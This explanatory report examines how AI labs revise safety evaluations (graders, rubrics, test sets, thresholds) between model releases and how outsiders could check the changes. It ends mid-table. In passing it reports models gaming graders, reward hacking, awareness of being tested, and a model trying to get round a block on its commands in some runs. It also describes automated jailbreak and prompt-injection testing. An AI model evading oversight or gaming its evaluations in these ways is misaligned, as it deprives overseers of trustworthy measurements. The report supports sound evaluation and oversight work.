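# How frontier AI labs change their safety tests between model releases, and how outsiders could check

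## What is a safety evaluation made of, and what is change control?

A safety evaluation runs an AI model on chosen tasks and scores how safely it behaves or how well it performs dangerous tasks. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run many of these tests before a release and publish results in a system card, a report released with the model. Some tests measure whether the model helps people who ask for something harmful. Others measure how much the model could help an attacker if it cooperated fully, for instance in planning a biological or cyber attack. The large labs also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that call for stronger safeguards when tests produce certain results.

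System cards usually compare the new model with the old one. *Silent Updates* (2026), a survey of nine AI providers, found that six publish safety comparisons between versions. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gives the change in refusal rate since Gemini 3 Pro. But labs also revise the tests between releases. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says that by "safer than its predecessor" it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". If the evals have since changed, part of the higher score may come from those changes.

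### One test from start to finish

Suppose a lab wants to know how often its new chatbot gives real help to a person who means to stalk somebody. (The lab, the test and the figures are invented.)

Staff first collect 3,000 prompts, some written by contractors and others taken from past conversations with users. Then the lab applies a dataset filter, the rule that decides which prompts enter the test. The filter removes duplicates and every prompt on which two reviewers disagreed about whether the company's content policy forbids an answer. That leaves 1,000 prompts, 200 in each of five categories, such as tracking a phone or finding a home address.

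The harness, the software that runs the model on the tasks, sends each prompt to the chatbot and stores the reply. Its settings include the chatbot's standing instructions, the tools the chatbot may use, the length limit and the number of tries, none of which appear in the headline figure. In this example, the harness collects one reply per prompt. A grader then marks each reply safe or unsafe. Graders can be people or simple programs, but for open-ended replies labs often use a second language model, which follows a rubric, the written criteria for a pass. The rubric in this example fails any reply that contains steps a stalker could follow.

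The grader fails 40 replies out of 1,000, so the lab reports a score of 96%. This is above the 95% threshold the lab's framework sets for release without extra safeguards. The system card records a gain of three points over the previous model, which scored 93%.

Real tests of this kind are similar. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models grade replies to harmful requests against company policy, using a metric called "not_unsafe", and tables compare each model with its predecessor. Thresholds can be less precise than a percentage. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and the company treated one GPT-5 model as meeting it without definitive evidence that it did.

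Now keep the invented chatbot exactly as it is and alter the test.

- **Filter:** A second review drops 100 prompts as ambiguous, and half of the failures happen to sit among them. The score becomes 880 out of 900, or 97.8%.
- **Harness:** The lab takes five replies per prompt and counts the prompt as failed if any one of them is unsafe. If every prompt carried the same independent 4% chance of failure on each try, the score would be 0.96 to the fifth power, about 81.5%. (Real failures cluster on certain prompts, so the drop would be smaller.)
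- **Rubric:** A new wording passes partial answers that leave out a crucial step. Fifteen of the 40 failures now pass, and the score is 97.5%.
- **Aggregation:** The lab reports the worst category instead of the average. If 20 of the failures fall in one category of 200, the score is 90%.
- **Threshold:** The lab raises the bar to 97%. The score stays at 96%, and the chatbot no longer clears it.

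The grader matters as much as its rubric. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of language models used to mark essays. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 shifted the marks by 133 points, about two thirds of a rubric step on each of five criteria. Essay marking differs greatly from safety testing, so the shift may not be the same size there, but a lab that upgrades its grader faces the same problem.

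The harness can also distort scores in a less visible way. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a public test of customer-service agents, AI systems that take actions as well as chat. One general-purpose agent scored 13 points below a specialised one. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, and the software recorded those conversations as failures. When Liu graded them under the test's own rule, the two agents tied.

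Statistics offer little protection against changes to the test. A confidence interval, the range of scores one would expect from repeating the test with similar questions, accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, gives a 95% interval of 74 to 89 for a score of 83 on 100 questions. For the invented chatbot, with 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from about 94.6% to 97.0%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the three-point gain over the old model. But the calculation would give the same result if the lab had rewritten the rubric between the two releases.

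### Change control

Change control is the practice of recording, justifying, approving and testing each change to a method before relying on it. It is standard in information security, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists it in its catalogue of controls as CM-3. NIST's explanation, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, covers the "proposal, justification, implementation, testing, review, and disposition" of changes. CSF Tools' *CM-3* gives the control itself, which requires an organisation to weigh the impact of a change before approving it and to keep records afterwards. A stricter version, in SPARTA's *CM-3(1)*, prohibits any change until it is approved and requires that named staff be notified when it is complete.

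NIST wrote these controls for computer systems, but they can be applied to an evaluation in five steps. For its new rubric, the invented lab would first give the revised test a new version number. Second, it would record the reason for the change, which is that the old rubric was failing harmless answers. Third, somebody would approve the change, preferably somebody with no stake in the release date. Fourth, the lab would test the impact by grading the same 1,000 stored replies under both rubrics. The score rises from 96.0% to 97.5% with no change in the chatbot, and those 1.5 points are the instrument effect, the part of a score difference that comes from the test. Fifth, the lab would notify readers. Under NIST's version, the notice goes to people inside the organisation, but many readers of a safety score are outside it, so the notice has to accompany the score wherever it is published.

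Much of this is already official advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the same group of institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which spans nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators who refine a test record what they changed, why, and how the change affected results. It also recommends that they always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for the models in a comparison.

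The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests the three-part version numbers common in software, where the first part changes for significant redesigns and the last for bug fixes. But a bug fix can change a score substantially. *Task Versioning*, the rulebook for Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 tests that the UK's AI Security Institute hosts, instead gives each test a number and a letter, as in "3-D". The number goes up whenever a change could make results for the same model non-comparable, such as a bug fix that affects results, new scoring logic, new data or new prompts. The letter tracks changes in how users call the software. Maintainers must also record each new version in a changelog. This scheme is better for readers of scores because it classifies changes by their effect on comparisons rather than by how large they looked to the programmer.

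A change to a safety evaluation can be flagged, listed or silent, depending on how much the lab discloses. A flagged change comes with a comparability note, a statement that scores from before and after the change should not be compared. A listed change appears in a changelog or methods section without that warning, and a silent change is not disclosed anywhere.

Liu found one of each in τ²-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. Release 1.0.1 changed the grading of banking tasks, and the maintainers warned that banking scores were not comparable across the release. This change was flagged and handled well, but it still moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Release 1.0.0 had changed the pass criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The maintainers listed the fixes in the changelog but did not say whether scores were still comparable, although re-grading older results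 under the new criteria changed models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. In the silent case, which involved telecom tasks, a re-grading command misread four older files and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, and the command printed no error.

The telecom fault went undisclosed because nobody had noticed it, so silence shouldn't be treated as proof of concealment. A label can also be misleading without any intent to deceive. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a safety leaderboard for robot-control models, describes a revision of the grading code that was released as "non-breaking" and without comparability notes. At the time of the audit, 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries still had not been re-scored.

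*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, flags its changes well. A short release table gives each version's date and what changed, and a note beneath it identifies which versions altered the scoring and which only added models.

### Who reads the scores

The first people to read a safety evaluation's results work at the lab. Anthropic uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. To these readers, a better score than the previous model's suggests that the recent training worked and that the current safeguards are sufficient.

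Customers use the comparison to decide what to buy. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, with the stated aim of helping users and decision-makers choose. A firm that already runs the older model will tend to infer that upgrading adds no risk. Regulators draw broader conclusions, such as that the precautions they accepted for the last model are enough for this one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists regulatory assessments, deployment decisions and scientific claims among the things that depend on such results.

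Outside reviewers are supposed to question the comparison between releases. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive access close to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. A reviewer with that access can ask whether the rubric changed. A customer has only the published material, which usually gives little detail. Reuel and colleagues checked roughly 102,000 published results on AI benchmarks of many kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Settings were missing most often when developers reported on their own models.

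### Why tests change

Most reasons for changing a test would apply just as well to a lab with no wish to flatter its model.

The most common complaint about an old test is saturation, which means that recent models score so near the limit that the test no longer separates them. By August 2025, OpenAI considered its standard set of forbidden requests "relatively saturated" and planned to stop publishing it. The replacement used longer conversations modelled on real use. OpenAI told readers to expect lower scores on it, and the change did make the models look worse.

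Bugs are another reason to change a test. Anthropic reports in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that its Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One fault was a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After fixes to the test, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic also reports that METR found tasks that told models to reach a stated score but failed them for not exceeding it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. Leaving such a fault in place for the sake of consistency would be hard to defend.

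Test questions also leak. Once a set is public, it can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well on questions they have already seen. The AAIMES Network therefore advises evaluators to hold back a large share of their questions, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private for the same reason. A lab that discovers a leak has to replace the questions.

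A safety evaluation also includes a standard that replies have to meet. A grader that checks replies against company policy needs a new rubric when the policy changes. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved its safety training from flat refusals towards answers that stay helpful within safe limits, and a grader that only counted refusals would have marked some of those answers as failures. New threats require new tests. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described its evaluations of users' emotional dependency on chatbots as still immature.

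The newest reason to change a test is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave otherwise in use. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses this "eval-awareness" together with external validity, which is whether test results hold outside the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card, in which a reviewing model judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema fairly complains that the card gives little idea of how much the awareness altered behaviour, or in which direction. An obvious response is to make the scenarios more realistic, which means changing the prompts or the harness.

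A lab could avoid every problem of comparison by never changing its tests, but the tests would become less informative each year. Scores on the stalking test would drift towards 99.9% for every model, partly because the prompts had leaked and partly because developers had learned to train for them. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on AI testing makes this point with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Any bug in the grader would also be permanent. Tests of dangerous capability have a further problem, because a harness from three years ago may fail to draw out what a new model can do, and the resulting low score would look like safety. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a prompt which suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do.

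Freezing a test is also hard because many graders are commercial models that the evaluator reaches over the internet by name, and the provider can change which model the name refers to. *Silent Updates* found that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" had referred to a series of different systems over nineteen months. A lab that relied on such a grader could leave its prompts, rubric and harness unchanged and still end up with a different test. To freeze the stalking test completely, the lab would need to keep its own copy of the grader and never update the software that runs it.

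## How do labs document changes to graders, rubrics and test sets?

Labs record most changes to their safety tests in the system card. Some notes appear beside the relevant table, and others appear in a log of amendments made after publication. The notes nearly always identify what changed, and most include a reason. Few show how much the change affected the scores, and it is hard to find one that identifies who approved it.

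### Retiring a test

OpenAI's replacement of its standard set of forbidden requests is the best documented change of this kind. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI printed results for the same models on both the old set and its successor, the Production Benchmarks. On the old set, OpenAI discussed only small differences between the larger GPT-5 model and its predecessor, o3, and attributed them to noise. On the new set, the faster GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs in the sexual exploitation category and judged the violations low in severity. A reader who had seen only the old set's results would probably have missed both regressions.

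By May 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), only the new test set remained. OpenAI built this set around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it repeats this in each card so that readers don't mistake the error rates for those of ordinary use.

OpenAI later retired two tests for a less convincing reason. Both measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. One used "connectors", which link the model to a user's outside accounts, and the other used search results and the output of software functions. OpenAI had reported both tests for several releases, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops them "because they are saturated by recent models". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, supports that reason for the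 connectors test, on which the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. But on the search and function-calling test, Sol scored 0.910 and Luna, the smallest model in the family, scored 0.897. Astra may have scored close to 1.000 on that test too, but OpenAI gives no Astra score for either test, so readers can't check.

The replacement tests use GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to invent attacks. OpenAI added the first GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, 2026, about three and a half weeks after publishing the card, so one generation of models has results from both the old and new tests. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Astra scored 99.99% on a companion test, in which the user openly tries to override the developer's instructions, and OpenAI already describes that test as saturated.

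Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, also describes replacing a test set. The new set contains conversations about influence operations, which are campaigns that use fake accounts or disguised messaging to sway the public. It has ten conversations for each of sixteen scenarios, and Anthropic says it covers everything the retired set did. It also covers less obvious kinds of help, such as debugging code or sorting posts for a campaign whose purpose becomes clear only gradually.

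Anthropic changed the grading criteria at the same time, so that partial help towards a harmful outcome now counts as harmful even if the model never completes the request. By contrast, the invented lab in the stalking test example used a rubric that let incomplete answers pass. Anthropic's stricter rule should lower scores or leave them unchanged. But because the scenarios changed too, and the text gives no score for Fable 5.1 on the retired set, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of any difference comes from harder conversations and how much from stricter grading.

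Tests of dangerous capabilities change as well. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI updated and expanded its tests of whether a model can speed up AI research, saying it wanted more realistic, end-to-end tasks. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI replaced two of the older biology tests for its highest risk level in the Astra card. Its author admits to lacking the expertise to judge the new choices, and most readers of a system card would lack it too.

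### Merging and renaming

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI notes two changes to its categories of harmful content. It merged "hate" and "harassment" because they overlapped, and it renamed "violence" as "gore" to separate graphic content from requests for help with violent acts. OpenAI describes the renaming as "a naming change, not a change in the underlying evaluation", so readers can match the new "gore" column to the old "violence" one. OpenAI repeated the note in the GPT-5.6 card.

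The merger is harder to follow. The table gives the combined score for four successive models (0.923, 0.852, 0.904 and 0.827), so readers can compare the models with each other, but it omits the separate scores that the combined one replaced. If a model improved on hate but got worse on harassment, the combined score could stay unchanged. OpenAI found that the fall from 0.904 to 0.827 was not statistically significant, using a paired test based on the prompts where the two models received different verdicts.

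Up to GPT-5.6, OpenAI's main metric for harmful requests was "not_unsafe", which it defined in terms of the model's output. In the Astra card, OpenAI instead reports a "safe completion rate" and checks that the model's "response and actions" are not disallowed. OpenAI doesn't explain in the section that introduces this metric whether it is a new measure or a new name for the old one.

The change appears to be mostly in name. In OpenAI's tests that simulate conversations about mental health, the metric's label changed from "not_unsafe" to "safe", but it is still defined as the share of the model's messages that do not violate safety policies. The image tests are still the ones introduced with ChatGPT agent in 2025, and only their label has changed.

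The word "actions" is the exception. The new definition would fail a conversation in which the model writes a harmless reply but sends a harmful message through a tool, and the old one might have passed it. It is unclear how often this happens in the Production Benchmarks, since OpenAI has a separate set of tests for models that act through tools. So the new metric is probably the same as the old one where the model only writes replies, and possibly stricter where it can also use tools. OpenAI could have made this clear with one sentence, like the one about gore.

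The new name can also mislead because OpenAI uses "safe completions" for the more helpful style of answer it began training for with GPT-5. The metric does not measure helpfulness, since a flat refusal passes under OpenAI's definition. The card covers needless refusals in a separate chart.

### Scores, rubrics and graders

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, shows how much a lab can disclose about a change in scoring. Graders mark each answer against a list of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card OpenAI therefore began to adjust scores for length. It estimated the effect by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness, and it published the resulting penalties. On the main version of the test, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains at the same rate below that length:

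adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

The adjustment can reverse a comparison. In OpenAI's table for GPT-5.6, GPT-5.1 has a raw score of 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol has 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. After adjustment, GPT-5.1 drops to 50.9 and Sol rises to 57.0, so Sol goes from 8.6 points behind to 6.1 points ahead. The table gives raw scores, adjusted scores and average lengths, so a reader who disagrees with the penalty can undo it.

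OpenAI has also disclosed a limit of the method. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that followed Astra, wrote answers about 45% shorter than its predecessor's, and its adjusted score fell by 3.8 points. OpenAI explains that answers this short fall outside the range it used to set the penalties. When it introduced the adjustment, OpenAI also switched to "an updated implementation" of HealthBench and recomputed earlier models' scores, but it did not describe what the update changed.

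Scoring rules can distort comparisons between models even when the rules stay the same. In a biology test for dangerous capability, a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes, which gives a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. It describes the rule as consistent with earlier cards. The LessWrong commentary on Astra argues that the few large gains in Astra's results are probably artefacts of this rule. That is plausible, because a model that refuses more often will score higher under the rule without knowing any more biology. A reader would need the refusal rates and the unadjusted scores to be sure.

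The cards vary in how much detail they give about graders. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave an unusually full account of the language model it used to find factual errors. People checked the same claims independently and agreed with the grader 75% of the time. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. For another set of factual tests, OpenAI named the grader, o3, and printed its instructions in an appendix. The same card describes the graders for replies to harmful requests only as "LLM-based grading models".

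The later cards also name the graders for some tests but not others. OpenAI names GPT-4o as the grader for its test of gender bias in GPT-5.5 Instant. For Astra, it names GPT-5.4 Thinking as the model that looks for signs that Astra was reasoning about how it would be graded, and quotes part of that grader's instructions. Neither card names the grader for the Production Benchmarks, the test set used for the first safety table in each. If OpenAI changed that grader between GPT-5.6 and Astra, readers could not tell from the description of the test.

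Labs sometimes give the reason for a grading change but not its effect. When OpenAI added the GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 card, it used a new version of its tests of whether models obey developers over users. OpenAI intended the new grading to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to trick. In the Astra card, OpenAI raised the number of categories of misbehaviour it looks for in coding work from six to eleven, "to be more comprehensive". More categories give the grader more reasons to flag a reply, so counts from earlier cards are harder to compare with the new ones. OpenAI applied the new list to both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, so its finding that Astra received about half as many serious flags still holds.

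### Two kinds of note in one Anthropic card

Anthropic runs a test called rewind-attacker to find out whether an automated attacker can get past a model's safeguards. The attacker is a language model without the usual training to refuse, and it plays a human tester seeking help with a cyberattack. It can send the protected model up to 400 requests. The test shows the attacker when a safeguard has blocked it and lets it return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files and sending a signal to the attacker's server, and a program checks whether the attack achieved it.

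The Fable 5.1 card lists five changes to this test since Anthropic's last report. Anthropic:

- improved the isolation of the test environment and the auditing of test records, and added a monitor for escapes;
- removed two tasks that no longer worked in the new environment;
- added seven tasks to make up for them;
- moved to a newer model for the grader that catches "reward hacking", which means reaching the stated goal by cheating;
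- settled on eight runs per model, for tighter error bars and reproducibility.

Anthropic then ran the revised test on Fable 5.1 and on three earlier models, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. A fair comparison requires rerunning earlier models on the revised test, and this rerun supports Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5.

The list doesn't show how the changes affected the scores. If the newer grader catches more fake successes, fewer attacks count and every model looks safer than before, but the models would all look less safe if the seven new tasks are easier for an attacker. The text gives no before-and-after scores for any of the three older models, although Anthropic presumably had them, and it doesn't identify the old or the new grader.

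Other notes in the same card are far shorter. Under the table of replies to harmful requests, Anthropic writes that previous models' scores differ from those in earlier cards "due to routine evaluation updates". The phrase appears under at least five tables and charts in all, including those on refusals of harmless requests, long conversations, social bias and elections. It could refer to corrected translations, new prompts, a different grader or a revised policy.

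There is little sign that these updates made the new model look better. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of the harmful requests without the consumer app's instructions, the lowest of the five results in the table. Opus 5 scored 96.34%. Anthropic discusses the gap and traces most of it to questions about illegal drugs. But the gap is only 1.67 points, and a reader may want to know whether the routine updates changed Opus 5's score by a tenth of a point or by more than the whole gap. Anyone can calculate the change from the old score in the public Opus 5 card, but that doesn't show what caused it.

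The contrast may be partly due to the size of the tests. Rewind-attacker has a modest number of tasks, so a change to one of them is noticeable. The set of harmful requests covers sixteen policy areas in seven languages, and staff probably edit it all the time. A complete list of edits would be tedious, and publishing the prompts would make them less useful for testing. But the lab could put a version number under the table, along with the number of prompts added, removed and re-graded.

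Anthropic sometimes states that a test has not changed. For harmful tasks carried out on a computer, it notes that the set of 112 tasks is the same as in the Opus 5 card. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of them and Opus 5 refused 93.75%, and readers can rule out a new set of tasks as the reason for the gap. However, the Opus figure averages runs with and without extended reasoning, while the Mythos figure uses only runs with it.

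### Changes in the conditions of a test

A lab can change a model's testing conditions without changing the prompts or the rubric. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card reports several such changes to a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, which collects attacks from public competitions. Attackers in those competitions tailor their attacks to particular models, so those models do worse on the benchmark than models that weren't targeted. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting results for some older models that had been targets. This made more data usable and allowed Anthropic to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks, for a total of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

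Anthropic also tightened its security rules for outside testing, which must now run with its blocking classifiers on. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, so the published result partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

Here Anthropic estimates the effect and gives more evidence than most notes do. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 handled (one success) and in 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself (four successes). The evidence is still thin, because there were so few successes and the two groups contain different requests.

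Results on the same benchmark are hard to compare between labs. Two days after Anthropic, OpenAI published results for Astra on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, with its own safeguards enabled. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's card. Six extra attacks are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The two cards do not show how much of it comes from the models and how much from each company's choice of safeguards.

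OpenAI changed a forecasting method in a way that prevented a fair check of its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Before releasing a model, the company has it rewrite the last reply in past conversations and uses automatic labels to estimate how often it will break OpenAI's content rules. After release, the company can compare the forecast with what happened. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that "significant changes in our simulation pipeline" meant the GPT-5.5 forecasts could not be compared with the model's actual record, but it does not describe the changes.

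In OpenAI's defence, it had called the earlier forecasts experimental. It also tested the new pipeline on GPT-5.5's real conversations, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, which is good for rare events. But this test shows that the method can reproduce rates OpenAI already knew, and a forecast is valuable mainly because it can turn out wrong. OpenAI wrote that it would prioritise checking its forecasts in future cards. The model-safety chapter of the Astra card contains no check of the GPT-5.6 forecasts and no new forecast of this kind, although OpenAI did use simulation to predict Astra's behaviour in coding work.

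### The general warning

OpenAI's cards also include a general caution about changes, which has become broader over time. In August 2025 OpenAI warned only that scores for older models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from those published at launch. By May 2026 it had added that the evaluations themselves were "subject to some variation". In July it said that readers should generally not compare the scores in its table with scores from elsewhere, because "policies, graders, datasets, and other measurement details evolve over time". The Astra card repeats this and explicitly mentions scores from previous system cards.

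Readers who follow this advice will take the older models' scores only from the new table, and those are usually the right ones to use. But the warning would be worded the same whether OpenAI had rewritten one rubric or all of them, so readers can't tell from it how much had changed.

OpenAI tests the latest version of each earlier model, so a new score for GPT-5.6 Sol may differ from the old one because the test changed, because Sol changed, or both. A baseline rerun can separate these causes only if the older model stays fixed. According to *Silent Updates*, each Anthropic model name since Claude 4.6 has referred to a fixed version. If Anthropic used those versions for its reruns, the differences it attributes to routine updates should come from the tests, apart from random variation.

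In *GPT-5.6*, a blog post reviewing the card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that "a lot of the measurements are incompatible with past system cards". Mowshowitz's main request was that OpenAI and Anthropic run their tests on each other's models, because readers can hardly tell whether a score is good without another to compare it with. Changes of method make this harder, because readers can't compare the score with past ones either.

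Mowshowitz's complaint is fair for the forecasts and for the tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI was still revising the jailbreak tests and called the results "directional rather than definitive". The complaint is less fair for HealthBench, where OpenAI's table goes back to GPT-5 with every score on the new basis. Mowshowitz does not object to new methods as such, and in the same post welcomes the shift in emphasis from hard prompts to forecasts based on real conversations. OpenAI could no longer check the earlier results of that forecasting method.

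### Amendments after publication

The Astra card appeared on September 3, 2026, and its change log had six entries by the end of the month. Two only add material about new products. The other four show how much a change log's value depends on what the lab keeps.

On September 22 OpenAI revised the HealthBench scores in Astra's card "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". The wrong scores had been up for nineteen days. OpenAI noted the correction in the log and beside both affected tables, but it doesn't explain what the misconfiguration was, and the card no longer contains the original scores. A reader without a saved copy can't tell whether the scores went up or down, or by how much.

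An earlier entry records that on September 9 OpenAI rewrote the section on whether Astra reasons about how it will be graded, and removed a plot comparing metrics "to reduce confusion". OpenAI had already renamed one measure from "undermining evaluation validity", the previous card's term, to "oversight gaming", which means that the model acts on its thoughts about grading in a way that makes the result invalid. The new term is clearly explained, and the added examples help. The plot may well have been confusing, but removing it also took away evidence that critics could have checked.

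The most useful entry is also dated September 22, when OpenAI added results for two smaller models. By then it had "slightly updated" five of its alignment tests, which check whether a model evades restrictions or deceives its users. It reran Astra on the new versions and kept the old results in the body of the card. In one of these tests, a second model blocks a command and the tested model is supposed to accept the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs on the old version and 7.3% on the new one, while Astra never tried on either. OpenAI doesn't describe the updates, and the new appendix refers readers to the main text, which describes the old versions of the tests.

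Anthropic also keeps change logs, and some are very detailed. In June 2026 it amended the card that covers Claude Fable 5, after changing how the model's safeguards respond to requests about developing advanced language models. The log lists the edits section by section, including a deleted footnote, with the reason, and the removal of the word "further" from one passage. It also records that Anthropic kept some text about the earlier safeguards and labeled it as such. These edits concern safeguards rather than test scores, but a similar entry would have suited OpenAI's HealthBench correction, with the old score, the new score and the fault on one line.

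### Reasons, effects and approval

The table shows what readers can learn from the notes on nine of these changes.

| Change | Reason given | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Production Benchmarks replace the standard set | Saturation | Results on both sets for the same models |
| OpenAI: "hate" and "harassment" merged | Overlap | Not shown |
| OpenAI: HealthBench adjusted for length | Long answers earn extra points | Raw and adjusted scores shown |
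| OpenAI: new forecasting pipeline | None for the specific changes | Not shown |
| OpenAI: HealthBench scores corrected | Misconfiguration | Not shown; old scores removed |
| OpenAI: five alignment tests updated | None | Some results on both versions |
| Anthropic: rewind-attacker revised | For three of the five changes | Not in the text; three older models rerun |
| Anthropic: new influence-operations set | Broader coverage | Not in the text |
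| Anthropic: "routine evaluation updates" | None | Only by comparing cards |

The table has no column for the approver because the labs don't name one for any of these changes. They do name decision-makers for other matters. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group recommended treating GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as below the highest level of cyber risk, but it doesn't say who approved retiring a prompt-injection test. Somebody may well have reviewed that decision, but outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer was independent of the team trying to ship the model.

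### Google, xAI, Meta and the wider field

*Silent Updates* covers the other large developers only partly. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 openly corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting. Meta's card for Llama 4 compares the model with Llama 3.3 on cyberattacks, child safety and weapons that could cause mass casualties. Google's cards also compare model versions. These comparisons don't by themselves show that the tests stayed the same.

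The survey behind these examples scored nine companies on 29 questions, for a maximum of 37 points. One author did the scoring from public documents and ordinary access to the companies' models, and a second checked whether the evidence supported each score. They collected more than 270 pieces of evidence and used archived web pages to recover older versions of documents. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. xAI scored 15 and Meta 8. The average was 16.4, about 44% of the maximum.

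These scores mainly reflect how well companies document changes to their models after release, not changes to graders or rubrics. A company could do well on most of the questions and still replace a grader without telling anyone. The scores are still relevant, because a company that rarely reports changes to its product may be no more open about changes to its tests.

Eight of the nine companies keep a public change log. Most of the logs cover new models and prices, but only three or four companies (the paper's text and its tally disagree) record changes in the behaviour of specific versions, and only two point out changes that matter for safety. Seven publish numerical safety results, but the paper found no way for an outsider to confirm, at any of the nine, that the model now on offer is the one described in the safety report.

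Even the name of the tested model can be too vague to identify the version. The GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers can call a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI does not state which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to meeting the survey's standard, because it names a fixed version and reports that it tested the final release. But some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to measure danger, but the published score may not come from the model on sale.

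The survey found that none of the nine companies ties its content policy to a particular model version. Usage policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apply to the whole service and can change at any time. If OpenAI revised a policy between two releases, readers could not tell from either release's card which version of the policy its graders had applied.

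## How do labs change the thresholds that trigger safeguards?

A lab can change a threshold by rewording its safety framework's description of a dangerous capability, or by changing the test score it takes as a sign that a model fits that description. The lab usually publishes new wording in a new version of the framework, but a new score may appear only as a different number in the next system card.

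OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both capability levels and test-score thresholds. In biology and chemistry, "High" means a model can meaningfully help novices, and "Critical" means, among other things, that it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Nobody can measure these capabilities directly, so OpenAI runs tests that approximate them. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign, though not proof, that a model has reached the level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the CEO or a delegate decides.

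### The numbers behind the wording

In the Astra card, OpenAI gives a cut-off for every biology test. In the table below, bracketed scores for the High tests count refusals as successes. For some Critical tests, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra trained without refusals, and the table shows the stronger of the two results.

| Test | Level | Cut-off | Basis for the cut-off | Score |
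|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.78% (63.11%) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 experts | 41.36% (45.37%) |
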